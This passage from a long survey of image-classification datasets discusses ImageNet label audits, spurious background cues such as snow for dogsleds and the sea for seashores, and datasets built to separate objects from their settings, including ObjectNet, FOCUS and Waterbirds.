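Pictures with several objects also make classifiers look worse than they are. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was about 10 points lower on these pictures, but the difference almost disappeared if naming any of the objects counted as correct. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that such pictures explain much of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. When they allowed 315 classifiers as many guesses as a picture had valid labels, the gap between the two datasets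 shrank substantially.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Anzaku and colleagues cite samples of 1,000 pictures from each set, in which 30.0% of the old pictures and 34.4% of the new ones had several valid labels. If accuracy is 10 points lower on such pictures, as Tsipras and colleagues measured, the 4.4-point difference would explain less than half a point of the drop. But these counts vary widely between studies. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports several labels for almost 48% of the pictures in ImageNetV2.

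### Rival labels that workers also accepted

When workers judged each label separately, their answers revealed another weakness of the original question. For nearly 40% of the pictures, they accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label, and for more than 70%, at least half as often. Even when they saw only one object in a picture, they sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for it. They chose far fewer when they saw the labels side by side.

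The rival labels came mostly from classifiers' guesses, so they were usually plausible, and the 40% doesn't mean that workers would accept an obviously wrong label. But ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds, and a worker who sees a picture of a terrier and the name of only one breed has little reason to suspect that the dog belongs to another. Tsipras and colleagues call the question "somewhat leading" and conclude that the search engines, with whatever errors and biases they had, may have largely determined what each class contains.

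The newest complete relabelling of the validation set, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), supports this concern. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators, grouped related classes together for them and let them consult predictions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which relabelled 625 classes, found that roughly 40% of pictures had several valid labels and roughly 5% had none.

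An error rate of 12% is far above the 0.3% that ImageNet's builders had found in their own check. Part of the difference probably comes from how closely each team compared similar classes. One of the corrected pictures shows a sidewinder that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper. The two snakes look nearly identical to non-experts, and Volkov and colleagues identified this one by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A worker who saw only the viper's definition could easily have accepted the photograph as a match.

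### How a fitting scene can carry a doubtful object

A yes-or-no question also gives the setting more influence than a choice between labels does. Suppose a worker must decide whether a picture contains a dogsled, and the only candidate is a dark shape too blurred to identify. Deng and colleagues had estimated that about 10% of search results were correct, so the odds that the picture contains a dogsled start at about 1 to 9. Suppose also that dogs on a snowy trail appear in 90% of the correct results and 5% of the wrong ones.

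The scene then has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. If the same shape is on a lawn with no dogs, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, and the probability falls to about 1%. A sensible worker would accept the first picture and reject the second, although the shape itself provides no evidence in either case.

If the worker had to choose between "dogsled", "snowmobile" and "Siberian husky", the snow would be little help because it fits all three, and the worker would have to look more closely at the shape and the dogs. A choice between labels reduces the influence of a setting only if the alternatives share that setting. Offering "dogsled", "teapot" and "goldfish" would be no better than asking a yes-or-no question.

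These numbers are invented, and Tsipras and colleagues did not test how scenes influence workers. They showed that workers accept fewer labels when they can compare them, and this could happen for terriers against a blank wall. Volkov and colleagues offer more direct evidence that people infer objects from context. They first asked annotators to label everything they could find, including objects only a few dozen pixels wide. Annotators could identify such objects only from their surroundings, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. Volkov and colleagues then limited the task to objects that people notice immediately.

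Auditors also found a picture labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. The scene may have led the original workers to accept the label, or they may have mistaken the bridge for a pier.

### Choosing pictures by caption alone

The audits by Tsipras and colleagues suggest that workers accepted too much, whereas Shirali and Hardt argue that choosing pictures by sight made ImageNet's classes too narrow. Both can be true, because a worker may accept the wrong breed of terrier and still reject a terrier in an odd pose. A step's ratio in the selection formula is its acceptance rate for one kind of picture divided by its rate for another, so even a lenient step can favour one kind. For example, workers who accept 95% of the snowy dogsled pictures and 80% of the others have a ratio of about 1.2.

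Shirali and Hardt's LAIONet is a caption-based version of ImageNet. Of the 400 million captions in LAION, 21 million contained a name for one of the ImageNet classes, but many used the word in another sense. "Puma", for example, is a synonym for "cougar" in WordNet, but on the web it usually means the brand. Comparing the captions with the class definitions removed most such cases. Shirali and Hardt also removed captions that fitted several classes, and removed pictures in which the class name appeared as text.

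Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet when every class was weighted equally. Weighting classes by their number of pictures in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, partly because the classifiers did worse on common objects. They also tended to do worse on classes where LAIONet's pictures were more varied than ImageNet's.

Since nobody checked LAIONet's labels by eye, some of the drop could come from wrong labels. Wrong labels would also make a class look more varied, so the link between variety and low accuracy doesn't rule them out. Shirali and Hardt point out that CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2 points between ImageNet and LAIONet, but that comparison favours LAIONet because CLIP was also used in selecting both LAION's pictures and LAIONet's captions. Keeping only the 50 best-matching captions per class still left a drop of 7 to 10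 points for models that did well on ImageNet, so a loose caption filter is unlikely to be the main cause.

Shirali and Hardt draw their explanation as two causal diagrams. In the diagram for LAIONet, only the caption influences the selection. They call the caption an information bottleneck because it carries much less information than the picture. The diagram for ImageNet adds an arrow from the picture to the selection, since workers looked at the pictures.

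If selection by workers makes a class more uniform, a stricter vote should make it more uniform still. Shirali and Hardt tested this with the three versions of ImageNetV2. The version with an average selection frequency of 0.73 was about as varied as LAIONet, while the version at 0.93 was more uniform and closer to ImageNet.

This is the best evidence that the vote itself narrows a class. All three versions use the same candidates, so differences between search engines or websites cannot explain the result. Wrong labels are also an unlikely explanation, because Recht and colleagues had removed them by hand. The result fits less well with ImageNet's own selection frequency, which was 0.71 by the 2019 count and should have made ImageNet resemble the most varied version. The new measurements by Engstrom and colleagues ease this conflict because they put ImageNet's selection frequency above that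 version's.

The original Flickr text of some ImageNet pictures had little in common with the class definition, and on average at least 5% of the other synsets matched that text better. Text alone is unlikely to explain why those pictures are in ImageNet, unless the search engines used text that is now missing. For a varied dataset, Shirali and Hardt recommend selecting pictures by a short description rather than by sight. For the dogsled, this would keep more pictures of sleds in garages, but also let in pictures whose captions mention a dogsled that isn't shown.

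### From narrower classes to more uniform settings

These studies measure how often workers accept pictures, how accurate classifiers are, and how varied the pictures in a class are, as measured with CLIP. They seldom measure the settings in which objects appear, so it is partly an inference that when workers' votes narrow a class, they also make its settings more uniform.

The inference is plausible, because workers judged whole pictures and an unusual scene can make an object harder to recognise. But the vote could also narrow a class by favouring close-ups. These show less of the background, so a strict vote might even weaken the link between a label and its setting, such as the link between sleds and snow.

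*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) provides a rare observation about the settings themselves. It presents a program that describes in words how two sets of pictures differ. The program found that ImageNetV2's "dining table" class has substantially more pictures of people posing for a photograph than ImageNet's. People are part of a table's setting, so the settings of this class changed between the two datasets. But the photographs also come from different years, and the comparison cannot show whether the workers' votes contributed to the change.

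A direct test would take the correct pictures of a class among the 208,145 candidates for ImageNetV2, note the setting of each, such as snow or no snow, and compare how often workers accepted each kind. None of these audits reports that comparison for any class.

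## 2021 to 2024: cues listed class by class, with dock, seashore and dogsled

The audits of ImageNet's labels seldom recorded what surrounded the objects. Trained classifiers offer another way to find out which settings go with which labels, because a classifier will learn to use snow for dogsleds only if snow helped to predict that label in training. Singla and Feizi examined a classifier in this way for part of ImageNet in 2021, and later work extended their list of cues to all 1,000 classes. The list gives snow as a spurious cue for "dogsled", boats for "dock" and, less convincingly, the sea for "seashore".

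### How Salient ImageNet finds cues

Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 to help build their dataset, Salient ImageNet. The network has a layer of 2,048 neurons just before it scores the classes. Each neuron produces one number per picture, its activation, which is high when the picture contains what the neuron detects, such as fur or wires. A class's score is essentially a sum of these activations, using weights specific to that class.

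It is often hard to tell what a neuron in an ordinary network detects, so Singla and Feizi used a network trained adversarially. In adversarial training, an algorithm makes small changes to the training pictures to provoke mistakes, and the network has to learn to give the right answer anyway. Earlier research had found that neurons in such networks often respond to things people can recognise.

Nobody could examine 2,048 neurons for every class, so Singla and Feizi ranked them by a simple measure:

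importance of a neuron for a class = its mean activation × its weight for that class.

The mean is taken over the training pictures that the network assigns to the class. Suppose a snow neuron has a mean activation of 2 on dogsled pictures and a weight of 0.5, so its importance is 1. A neuron for sled runners has a weight of 1.5, but the runners are hidden in most pictures, so its mean activation is only 0.4 and its importance is 0.6. The snow neuron ranks higher, even though the runners contribute more when they are clearly visible.

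Singla and Feizi kept the five most important neurons for each class. An earlier method identified neurons connected with the network's mistakes, but this approach can miss a cue that leads the network to the correct answer for the wrong reason. If every dogsled picture contained snow, a network that relied on snow would make no mistakes on them.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then judged the neurons. For each one, they saw the five pictures that activated it most, with a heatmap showing which regions were responsible. They also saw versions of the pictures in which an algorithm had exaggerated whatever the neuron detects. These helped when a heatmap covered several things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the exaggerated version showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

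The workers saw the pictures alongside the class's name and definition, links to Wikipedia and three sample photographs. They had to say whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or part of the background, and why. Five workers judged each feature, and Singla and Feizi counted it as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background".

### From 232 classes to 1,000

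The first study covered 232 classes, chosen mainly because existing networks classified them especially well or especially badly. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) repeated the procedure for the other 768 classes and found 468 more spurious features.

The full list has 5,000 class-feature pairs, of which 4,370 are core and 630 are spurious. The spurious pairs are concentrated in certain classes. At least one appears in 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five features are spurious. If the 630 had been scattered at random, about 490 classes would have had at least one, and most likely no class would have had five.

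The list was based on five pictures per neuron and might not hold for the rest of the class, so Singla and colleagues tested it on the 260 training pictures in each class that most activated a neuron. They showed workers 15 of these, the five with the lowest activations and ten chosen at random from the rest. Most workers agreed that the heatmaps focused on the same thing in 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the list is less reliable for the setting than for the object.

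Researchers can also use the heatmaps to test other networks, by adding noise to the highlighted regions and measuring how much accuracy drops. For the class "drake", a male duck, noise in any of the spurious regions lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 points, while noise in any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5. Singla and colleagues compared 42 networks and found that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks were. This fits the earlier comparison of ViT-L, a transformer, with ResNet-152.

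They also found that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. Since the list comes from an adversarially trained ResNet, it may contain cues that affect ordinary networks less.

### Fifteen classes with no core feature in the top five

The heatmaps of core features can serve as rough outlines of the object, but 15 classes had no core features. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, in *Hard ImageNet*, paid workers to outline the objects in these classes by hand. The classes are dogsled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. Dock and seashore are not among them, so each had at least one core feature among its five.

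The outlines let Moayeri and colleagues remove the objects and test models on what was left. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 and of DeiT, a small transformer, to choose among the 15 classes.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Object painted grey | 75.9% | 84.2% |
| Box around the object painted grey | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Box filled with neighbouring background | 67.4% | 81.2% |

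Guessing would score 6.7%. These figures make the task look easier than it usually is, because few settings are as different as an ice rink, a keyboard and a rainforest. But DeiT still named the right class more than half the time when it chose among all 1,000 classes. In the earlier test by Sehwag's group, which covered all of ImageNet, the strongest network scored 5.88% with the objects painted white. The two tests used different networks and edits, and Sehwag's group excluded the smallest objects, but the large gap suggests that these classes are unusual.

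Moayeri and colleagues explain this mainly by the size and position of the objects. These objects take up much less of the picture than those in 20 more typical ImageNet classes, and are often off-centre. Some are small, like a hockey puck. Others have an awkward shape, like a ski, or appear with something much larger, as a balance beam does with a gymnast. Researchers usually crop pictures to the centre before testing a network, and in some cases this removed the object completely, so the network could be right only by using the setting.

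Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central in their images, so size cannot explain why those classes are on the list. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that their surroundings, dense foliage and a baseball field, are very easy to recognise.

### Hands, cages and watermarks

Another method is to change a picture until the classifier gives a chosen answer, then look at what has appeared. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this with an adversarially trained network in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, limiting how much of the picture could change. Steering a picture of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but steering it towards "white shark" produced a grid of bars instead.

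Many training pictures for "white shark" show parts of the cages that protect the divers taking them. For "tench", a freshwater fish, the method produced human fingers and sometimes faces, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. Boreiko and colleagues report that a large fraction of the training pictures in both classes contain these cues, but do not give counts.

Both cases suggest that the link between object and setting comes from the photographer. A tench spends almost none of its life in somebody's hands, and the cage is near the shark only because people want to see the shark up close. In the selection formula, the step at which somebody takes a picture would account for nearly all of the link, unless the formula counts only moments when a person with a camera is nearby.

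The class "granny smith", a green apple, has a cue that can only come from the collection process. Of about 1,300 training pictures, 90 had a watermark, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. When Boreiko and colleagues added a similar watermark to ImageNet's test pictures, the share of pictures labelled "granny smith" by a standard ResNet-50 that belonged to the class fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. The iStockphoto watermark appeared in only about 4% of the class's training pictures, so a cue need not be common to have an effect, and it matters more that the cue is even rarer in other classes.

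### Cues that trigger a label on their own

*Spurious Features Everywhere*, by an overlapping group at the University of Tübingen, looks only for harmful cues, because people also use an object's setting to become more confident about what it is. A cue is harmful if it is enough to trigger the label when the object is absent. A bird feeder is a harmful cue because networks label pictures of empty feeders "hummingbird".

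Within each class, the Tübingen group looked for the combinations of neurons that varied most from picture to picture, rather than judging neurons one at a time. They used principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data. Each combination adds to or subtracts from the class's score, and for each one the group altered a plain grey picture to increase its contribution. If the result showed a bird feeder without a bird, and the network confidently called it a hummingbird, the cue was probably harmful.

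One researcher checked ten combinations per class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and a second researcher reviewed the results. They agreed on 322 harmful cues in 230 classes. For each of 100 of these cues, they collected 75 real photographs that showed the cue but not the object. They kept only photographs that at least two of four networks got wrong, so the collection shows that such mistakes happen in ordinary pictures but can't be used to estimate how often.

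Salient ImageNet lists more cues, 630 in 357 classes, but its test is looser and it misses some. For 46 of the 100 classes in the photograph collection, including tench, it lists no spurious feature. The Tübingen group attribute this to the choice of neurons, since the five most important ones for a class often respond to much the same pictures. For the hummingbird, these neurons missed the feeder, which is fully visible in about 15% of the training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

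The group also tested whether networks could distinguish photographs showing only the cue from real pictures of the class, using a score where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. A large ConvNeXt network trained only on the 1,000 classes scored 0.803 on average. A version first trained on ImageNet's full set of about 21,000 classes scored 0.910. The larger set has a separate class for bird feeders, so training on it pushes a network to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds.

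### Three classes and their listed cues

Salient ImageNet records cues as heatmaps. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) needed cues in words to test a method for explaining a network's decisions, so in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* they described the spurious features of 40 randomly chosen classes themselves, including dogsled, dock and seashore.

| Class | WordNet's definition, in short | Spurious cues in words | In Hard ImageNet? |
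|---|---|---|---|
| Dogsled | a sleigh that dogs pull | snow, dog, husky, tree, trees | yes |
| Dock | a landing in a harbour where ships load, unload or undergo repairs | boat, boats, ship, yacht, water, sea, lake | no |
| Seashore | the shore of a sea or ocean | seawater, ocean, water, sea | no |

The number of words in a row is a poor guide to the number of distinct cues, because Piratla and colleagues included synonyms and plurals to catch every match. "Dog" and "husky", for example, may describe a single feature. Readers also can't tell from the words how many pictures contain a cue or at which step of collection it entered.

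### Dogsled: the dogs are in the definition, the snow is not

Snow is the clearest case of the three because it is neither part of the sled nor in the definition, so its link to the label must come from the world and from how the images were collected. The earlier calculations used invented numbers for both. The lists of cues do not provide real ones, but they show that the link was strong enough for a network to learn. The link with trees probably has a similar origin, since many sled trails run through forests.

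By Singla and Feizi's wording, the dogs are core because they are in the definition of a dogsled, but spurious because they are not part of the sled. The 2022 extension avoids this conflict by defining core features as always part of the object itself.

On that reading the dogs are spurious, which seems right for a program that has to find the sled. A definition can mention things that are not part of the object. WordNet's definition of a ski mentions the snow it glides over, and snow is also listed as a spurious cue for skis.

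The dogs can help identify a dogsled when the sled alone may not be enough. An empty sled in a shed could be for dogs or for a child, but a team of dogs in harness shows which it is. Under the formal definition that Singla and Feizi borrowed, a spurious cue adds no information about the label once the core features are known. The dogs meet this definition only if the sled's construction already shows what it is for. Snow comes closer to meeting it, because it would be equally likely around either kind of sled.

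The 2010 ImageNet competition provides a small example of how these cues affect a classifier. ISI's *ILSVRC2010 annotation results #89001-#90000*, from a laboratory at the University of Tokyo, lists an early program's top five guesses for individual pictures. For one dogsled picture, the guesses were, in order, dogsled, snowmobile, husky, bobsled and timber wolf. All of these go with snow or look like sled dogs. But bobsleds and snowmobiles also have runners or skis, so the program may have responded partly to the sled's shape.

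Hard ImageNet gives better evidence that networks use cues other than the sled to recognize this class. None of the five most important features for the class was part of the sled. Moayeri and colleagues also show a dogsled picture in which a network's heatmap lies on the dogs, though they chose it as an example of a heatmap that misses the object.

### Dock: a structure defined by its use

A dock is a physical object, but its use makes it a dock. The same wooden platform could be a pier, a boardwalk or a stage. Boats are the most visible sign of that use, and a photograph that includes a working dock will usually include some.

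Boats are clearly separate objects, and a dock is still a dock without them, so they are spurious by the rule of the vote. Like the dogs, though, they can still provide information about the label when the whole structure is in view. ImageNet has a separate class for piers, and someone choosing between "dock" and "pier" might reasonably look for a ship being unloaded.

The water is closer to the meaning of "dock". WordNet places a dock in a harbour, so there must be water nearby. Its definition also says a dock may have gates to let water in or out, so a dry dock with a ship standing on blocks is still a dock. On balance, it is defensible to call the water in a particular picture "spurious", though a dock that never had any water would make no sense.

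The link between "dock" and boats and water comes partly from the meaning of the word and partly from the fact that docks are in harbours. Collection may have strengthened the link, for example if photographers prefer a full marina to an empty one in winter, but the lists of cues cannot separate these influences.

ISI also show the early program's guesses for two dock pictures. For one, it guessed dock, fireboat, submarine, dam and container ship, all found on or near water. For the other, it guessed steam locomotive, covered wagon, projector, shield and cannon. The second dock had no water, but that may not be why the program failed, since it also made wild guesses for many pictures of ordinary objects.

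The cues listed for "boathouse", another class in Piratla and colleagues' table, include dock as well as lake, water, boat and shore. Here the dock is part of the setting instead of the object. The same thing in the same photograph can therefore count as object or context, depending on the label.

### Seashore: a scene with no separate object

Unlike a sled, a seashore cannot be separated from its setting, because it is by definition the place where land and sea meet. Without the sea, only sand or rock would remain, which could be part of a desert or a quarry. Every correct picture should therefore show or at least imply the sea, regardless of which pictures photographers like to take or search engines rank highly.

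These judgements can be set out by asking the same questions about each cue.

| Cue and class | Is it part of the object? | Does the definition involve it? | Does the label still fit without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow for dogsled | no | no | yes |
| Dogs for dogsled | no | yes | yes |
| Boats for dock | no | yes | yes |
| Water for dock | doubtful | yes, through the harbour | sometimes, as in a dry dock |
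| Sea for seashore | depends on what "shore" covers | yes | no |

The sea should therefore be a core feature of the seashore by Singla and Feizi's first definition. The formal definition gives the same result. If the land were the only core feature, the sea could add no information once the land was known, but it adds a great deal because it distinguishes a beach from a sand dune.

A seashore has to include the sea, but the sea alone is poor evidence for the label "seashore". The open ocean has no shore, and ImageNet has other classes that show water meeting land, including "lakeside" and "sandbar".

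Piratla and colleagues describe the features in their table as co-occurring but irrelevant, and give the door behind a doormat as their example. They counted their method as successful if it ranked one of the listed words highly among 2,020 candidates. For the seashore class, its top two words were "beach" and "sea". Their scoring counted "sea" as an unwanted cue that the method had discovered, though most people would call it a good description of a seashore.

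### Did the wording of the vote produce this result?

The workers could describe a feature as part of the main object, a separate object or part of the background. These options assume that the picture has a main object with other things around it. In a photograph of a beach, the sea often fills the distance, which people commonly call the background, so a worker could choose that option without thinking that the sea is irrelevant to a seashore.

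The first version of the instructions asked whether removing a feature would change the label. Under that version, the sea might have counted as a core feature instead, since removing it does change the label. The later question fixed the problem with the dog's limbs but may have caused this one with seashores.

The claim that the wording caused the listing is an inference. The workers had to give reasons for their answers, and those reasons could confirm or refute it. Other explanations are possible. The workers saw WordNet's definition and may have taken "shore" to mean only the strip of land beside the water, in which case the sea is next to the shore and not part of it. The highlighted feature may also have been more specific than the words "water" and "sea" suggest, such as a patch of open water far from the beach.

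Chance may also have affected the list. Suppose 40% of workers would put a certain feature outside the main object. If five workers vote independently, the probability that at least three do so is 32%. If all five features of a class were equally debatable, the probability that at least one would be listed as spurious would be 85%. A class can therefore easily get onto the list when people disagree about where the object ends, even if most people consider each feature part of it.

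### Mountains as object and background

Another feature in the same dataset, found by Singla and colleagues, is a neuron that probably detects mountains. Workers judged it spurious for the classes ski, alpine ibex and marmot, but core for valley, volcano and a class the paper calls "Mountains", presumably "alp".

Most of this makes sense, though Singla and colleagues call it surprising. A mountain is part of an alp or a volcano, and part of the setting for a ski or a marmot. A network that recognises mountains can use the same neuron for all four classes, because nothing in its training distinguishes what a label means from what tends to appear nearby. The verdict on skis also fits the three sources used for dogsleds. People ski in the mountains and photograph the view, but mountains are not part of what "ski" means.

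The valley resembles the seashore in that its surroundings could be considered separate from it. A valley is the low land between higher ground, so one could argue that the mountains only surround it. Yet the workers treated the mountains as part of the valley and the sea as separate from the shore. The definitions do not justify this difference. It could come from the pictures, since a valley's slopes run into its floor with no clear boundary, whereas the line between sand and water is easy to see.

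The vote can work for scenes, as the valley and the class "alp" show. The spurious cues listed for "alp" are the sky, the clouds and the colour blue, none of which is part of a mountain. The wording therefore cannot have misled workers about every landscape, so the explanation for the seashore must involve something particular to that class or to its five voters.

### What "spurious" can mean for a place

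The Tübingen group's test avoids part of this dispute because it concerns what the network does. If a network labels a picture of the open ocean "seashore", the label is wrong whether or not the sea is part of the word's meaning, because the sea has triggered it without a shore. Using the sea together with the beach would not count as a mistake under the test.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* acknowledges that spurious features are hard to define properly. It starts with features that often accompany an object but do not guarantee its presence. That description also fits a car's wheels, which can lie in a garage without the car. A person still has to decide which features belong to the object, such as a car's wheels, and which do not, such as the feeder near a hummingbird.

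If researchers add noise to the sea and a network stops recognising the seashore, the drop counts as reliance on a spurious feature because the sea was marked as one, although the network may have learned the label correctly. Training with the same masks could even teach a network to ignore the sea. The same test does measure spurious reliance when the noise is added to the snow around dogsleds. Whether it does so for docks depends on whether the label should cover a landing with no ship in sight.

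Disputed scenes are unlikely to change the overall count much. ImageNet has about ten classes for natural landforms, among them seashore, valley, alp and volcano. With five features each, they can account for at most 50 of the 630 spurious cues. Built places such as docks, patios and shops raise similar questions and would add to that number. Patio is one of the 15 classes without a core feature in the top five, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest that networks rely on the furniture. The furniture is separate from the patio by any of these definitions, but a patio without it may be hard to tell from a driveway.

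## 2019 to 2026: datasets designed to separate object from setting

Researchers can use edited pictures and lists of cues to show that a classifier relies on snow, but both methods start from photographs that people had already taken and selected. From 2019, several groups changed the data itself. Some put objects in settings that a plain search seldom returns, by paying people to take new photographs, searching for unusual settings by name, or pasting objects onto chosen backgrounds. Others marked the objects in existing pictures so that training could treat the rest of each picture differently.

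### ObjectNet: photographs taken to instructions

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had Mechanical Turk workers photograph objects in their own homes. A program randomly picked the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. The worker's phone displayed the outline of a box in the chosen rotation, and the worker lined the object up with it before taking the picture.

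If every object is as likely to be placed in the bedroom as in the kitchen, the room has a likelihood ratio of 1 and no longer helps to predict the label. Barbu and colleagues also tried to limit other kinds of selection. They gave workers a short description of the object but no sample picture, because a sample might have led workers to choose a typical specimen. Checkers could reject a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, so that the dataset wouldn't favour pictures that people find easy to recognise.

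The 5,982 workers took 95,824 pictures, and 50,000 remained after checking. About 23% of the pictures showed a screen, because workers who didn't have the object photographed an image of it. Another 20% came from places where many workers did their tasks together, and Barbu and colleagues removed these because the same backgrounds kept appearing.

ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared classes, six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), did 40% to 45% worse than on ImageNet's test images.

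The room, angle and rotation all changed at once, so this drop does not isolate the effect of backgrounds, though people often cite it as evidence about them. If a network fails to recognise a chair lying on its back in a bathroom, the cause may be the bathroom or the chair's position. Workers also used ordinary phones in indoor light, often without anything to steady the object. But the objects are mostly centred and rarely hidden, which should make them easier to recognise than ImageNet's.

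A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much the background contributes. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, tested a small ConvNeXt network that got 82.4% of ImageNet's validation pictures right but only 25.7% of ObjectNet's. Automatically cropping each ObjectNet picture to the object raised accuracy to 39.3%, while cutting the margins off every picture, without looking for the object, raised it to 37.5%. Both kinds of crop remove background and enlarge the object, so the improvement isn't all due to the background. Even with the object crop, accuracy was still about 43 points lower than on ImageNet, and most of that gap must come from other things, such as the rotations, the camera angles and the objects people happened to own.

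The gap also depends on the model. SigLIP2, a newer model trained on pictures with text, got 60.7% of the intact ObjectNet pictures right, and cropping lowered this to 59.4%.

ObjectNet can include only things that people can safely move around a home. Barbu and colleagues started with 420 household objects and removed 55 for reasons such as being alive, private, dangerous or too heavy, and another 52 because they were too rare. The dataset therefore has no docks or dogsleds, and no snow or open water. Some links between object and setting remain, because people hold some objects more often than others and a hand can become a cue, as it did for the tench.

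Placing objects in random rooms also makes the dataset unlike an actual home, where most kettles are in the kitchen. The 40% to 45% drop therefore does not estimate how often a classifier would fail in a home. Researchers also cannot use ObjectNet to correct a classifier, because its terms forbid training on the pictures. Each picture has a one-pixel red border so that anyone can check whether it has ended up in a training set.

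*GeoDE* (2023) also uses new photographs, from six regions of the world, including Africa and Central and South America. To find objects that look different from place to place, such as stoves, the team searched the tags of two existing datasets, Dollar Street and GeoYFCC, using simple programs and their own judgement. They dropped tags that don't name objects, such as "arctic", which avoids classes like "seashore" whose setting is hard to define. They also merged "stupa", "temple", "church", "mosque" and "chapel" into one class.

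Merging these tags changes which cues predict the label. A stupa may have a typical landscape around it, but a class that also includes churches and mosques has much more varied surroundings. The team also removed wild animals that don't live in all the regions, such as the camel. This makes the regions easier to compare but excludes animals whose settings are probably among the most predictable.

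### FOCUS: searches that name the setting

Commissioned photographs are impractical for ships or deer. For the FOCUS dataset, Kattakinda and Feizi returned to search engines but added a setting to each query. COCO's builders had also paired objects with scenes, but they chose scenes where the objects often appear, while Kattakinda and Feizi wanted unusual settings as well. They combined the names of ten objects (truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, horse, deer, frog and bird) with phrases such as "in fog", "on grass", "at night" and "on a street". This works because even an odd query like "bird indoors" returns a few relevant pictures.

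The searches produced about 37,000 pictures, but many lacked the object or the setting. Workers recorded the time of day, the weather and the locations in each picture. The dataset includes about 21,000 of the pictures.

Naming the setting in a search can counteract a search engine that ranks typical pictures first, but the search can still only find photographs that somebody has taken and put online. Although Kattakinda and Feizi searched for frogs on snow and deer in the rain, FOCUS has only seven pictures of frogs with snow and two of deer in the rain. It has 1,606 pictures of ships with water and 105 of ships with grass.

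Kattakinda and Feizi distinguish two reasons why a combination of object and setting may be rare in a dataset. Ships on grass are rare in the world, while planes on water are rare in ImageNet because it has no class for seaplanes. Both combinations count as uncommon in FOCUS.

The two cases test different things, however. A ship may look the same on grass as at sea, so if a network fails on the ship on grass, the missing water is a likely reason. A seaplane has floats and often a different shape from an airliner. A network trained on ImageNet might fail to recognise it even on a runway, because the training images included very few such planes.

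Of the pictures in FOCUS, 14,144 have no uncommon attribute, 5,974 have one, 674 have two and 21 have three. Kattakinda and Feizi tested eight models, and all of them became less accurate as the number of uncommon attributes rose from zero to two. They left out the pictures with three because there were so few. The drop in accuracy between pictures with no uncommon attribute and pictures with at least one ranged from 21.6 points for CLIP to 29.8 points for a ResNet.

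They also compared common and uncommon pictures for one attribute at a time:

| Model | Drop at night | Drop in uncommon weather | Drop in uncommon locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 points | 23 points | 20 points |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 11 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 11 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| CLIP | 0 points | 17 points | 15 points |

Fog, rain and snowfall can hide the object, so the weather column mixes poor visibility with an unfamiliar setting. The location column is a better measure of reliance on the setting, but the scoring distorts it. The models chose from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and any answer other than the right kind of object counted as wrong. For a dog on a beach, "seashore" would be wrong even though it describes the picture. The audits of ImageNet found the same problem, that an image can have several valid labels, and it affects some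 locations more than others.

Kattakinda and Feizi acknowledge that deciding which locations are uncommon is partly subjective. To support their choices, they measured the share of pictures in each location that looked unlike ImageNet's. For trucks, the share was 66% on streets and 79% among rocks, which fits their choices. But for dogs it ranged only from 26% on streets to 33% in water, so the measure gives little support for dividing those locations into common and uncommon.

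Kattakinda and Feizi also used FOCUS to estimate how often different settings appear in ImageNet. They trained classifiers on FOCUS to recognise time of day, weather and location, then ran them on ImageNet, and found that darkness and bad weather were severely underrepresented. The counts are rough, because the classifiers agreed with people on only 71% to 75% of a sample of 5,000 pictures. The counts are also totals for the whole dataset, so, like PASCAL's extra winter pictures, they don't show whether a setting is tied to any particular label.

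Training on such pictures improves accuracy, at least on similar ones. Kattakinda and Feizi retrained the last layer of ViT-B/16 on 70% of FOCUS. The model's accuracy on the remaining pictures rose by 40% for those with one uncommon attribute and 56% for those with two. Some of this gain may come from learning which labels the test accepts, such as "dog" instead of "seashore".

### Waterbirds, UrbanCars and Spawrious: correlations set in advance

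Researchers who compose images themselves can control exactly how often an object appears in each setting. The most widely used dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds. Its only misleading cue is the background. Li, Evtimov and colleagues point out in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that real images usually contain several such cues, and they built UrbanCars to study two at once.

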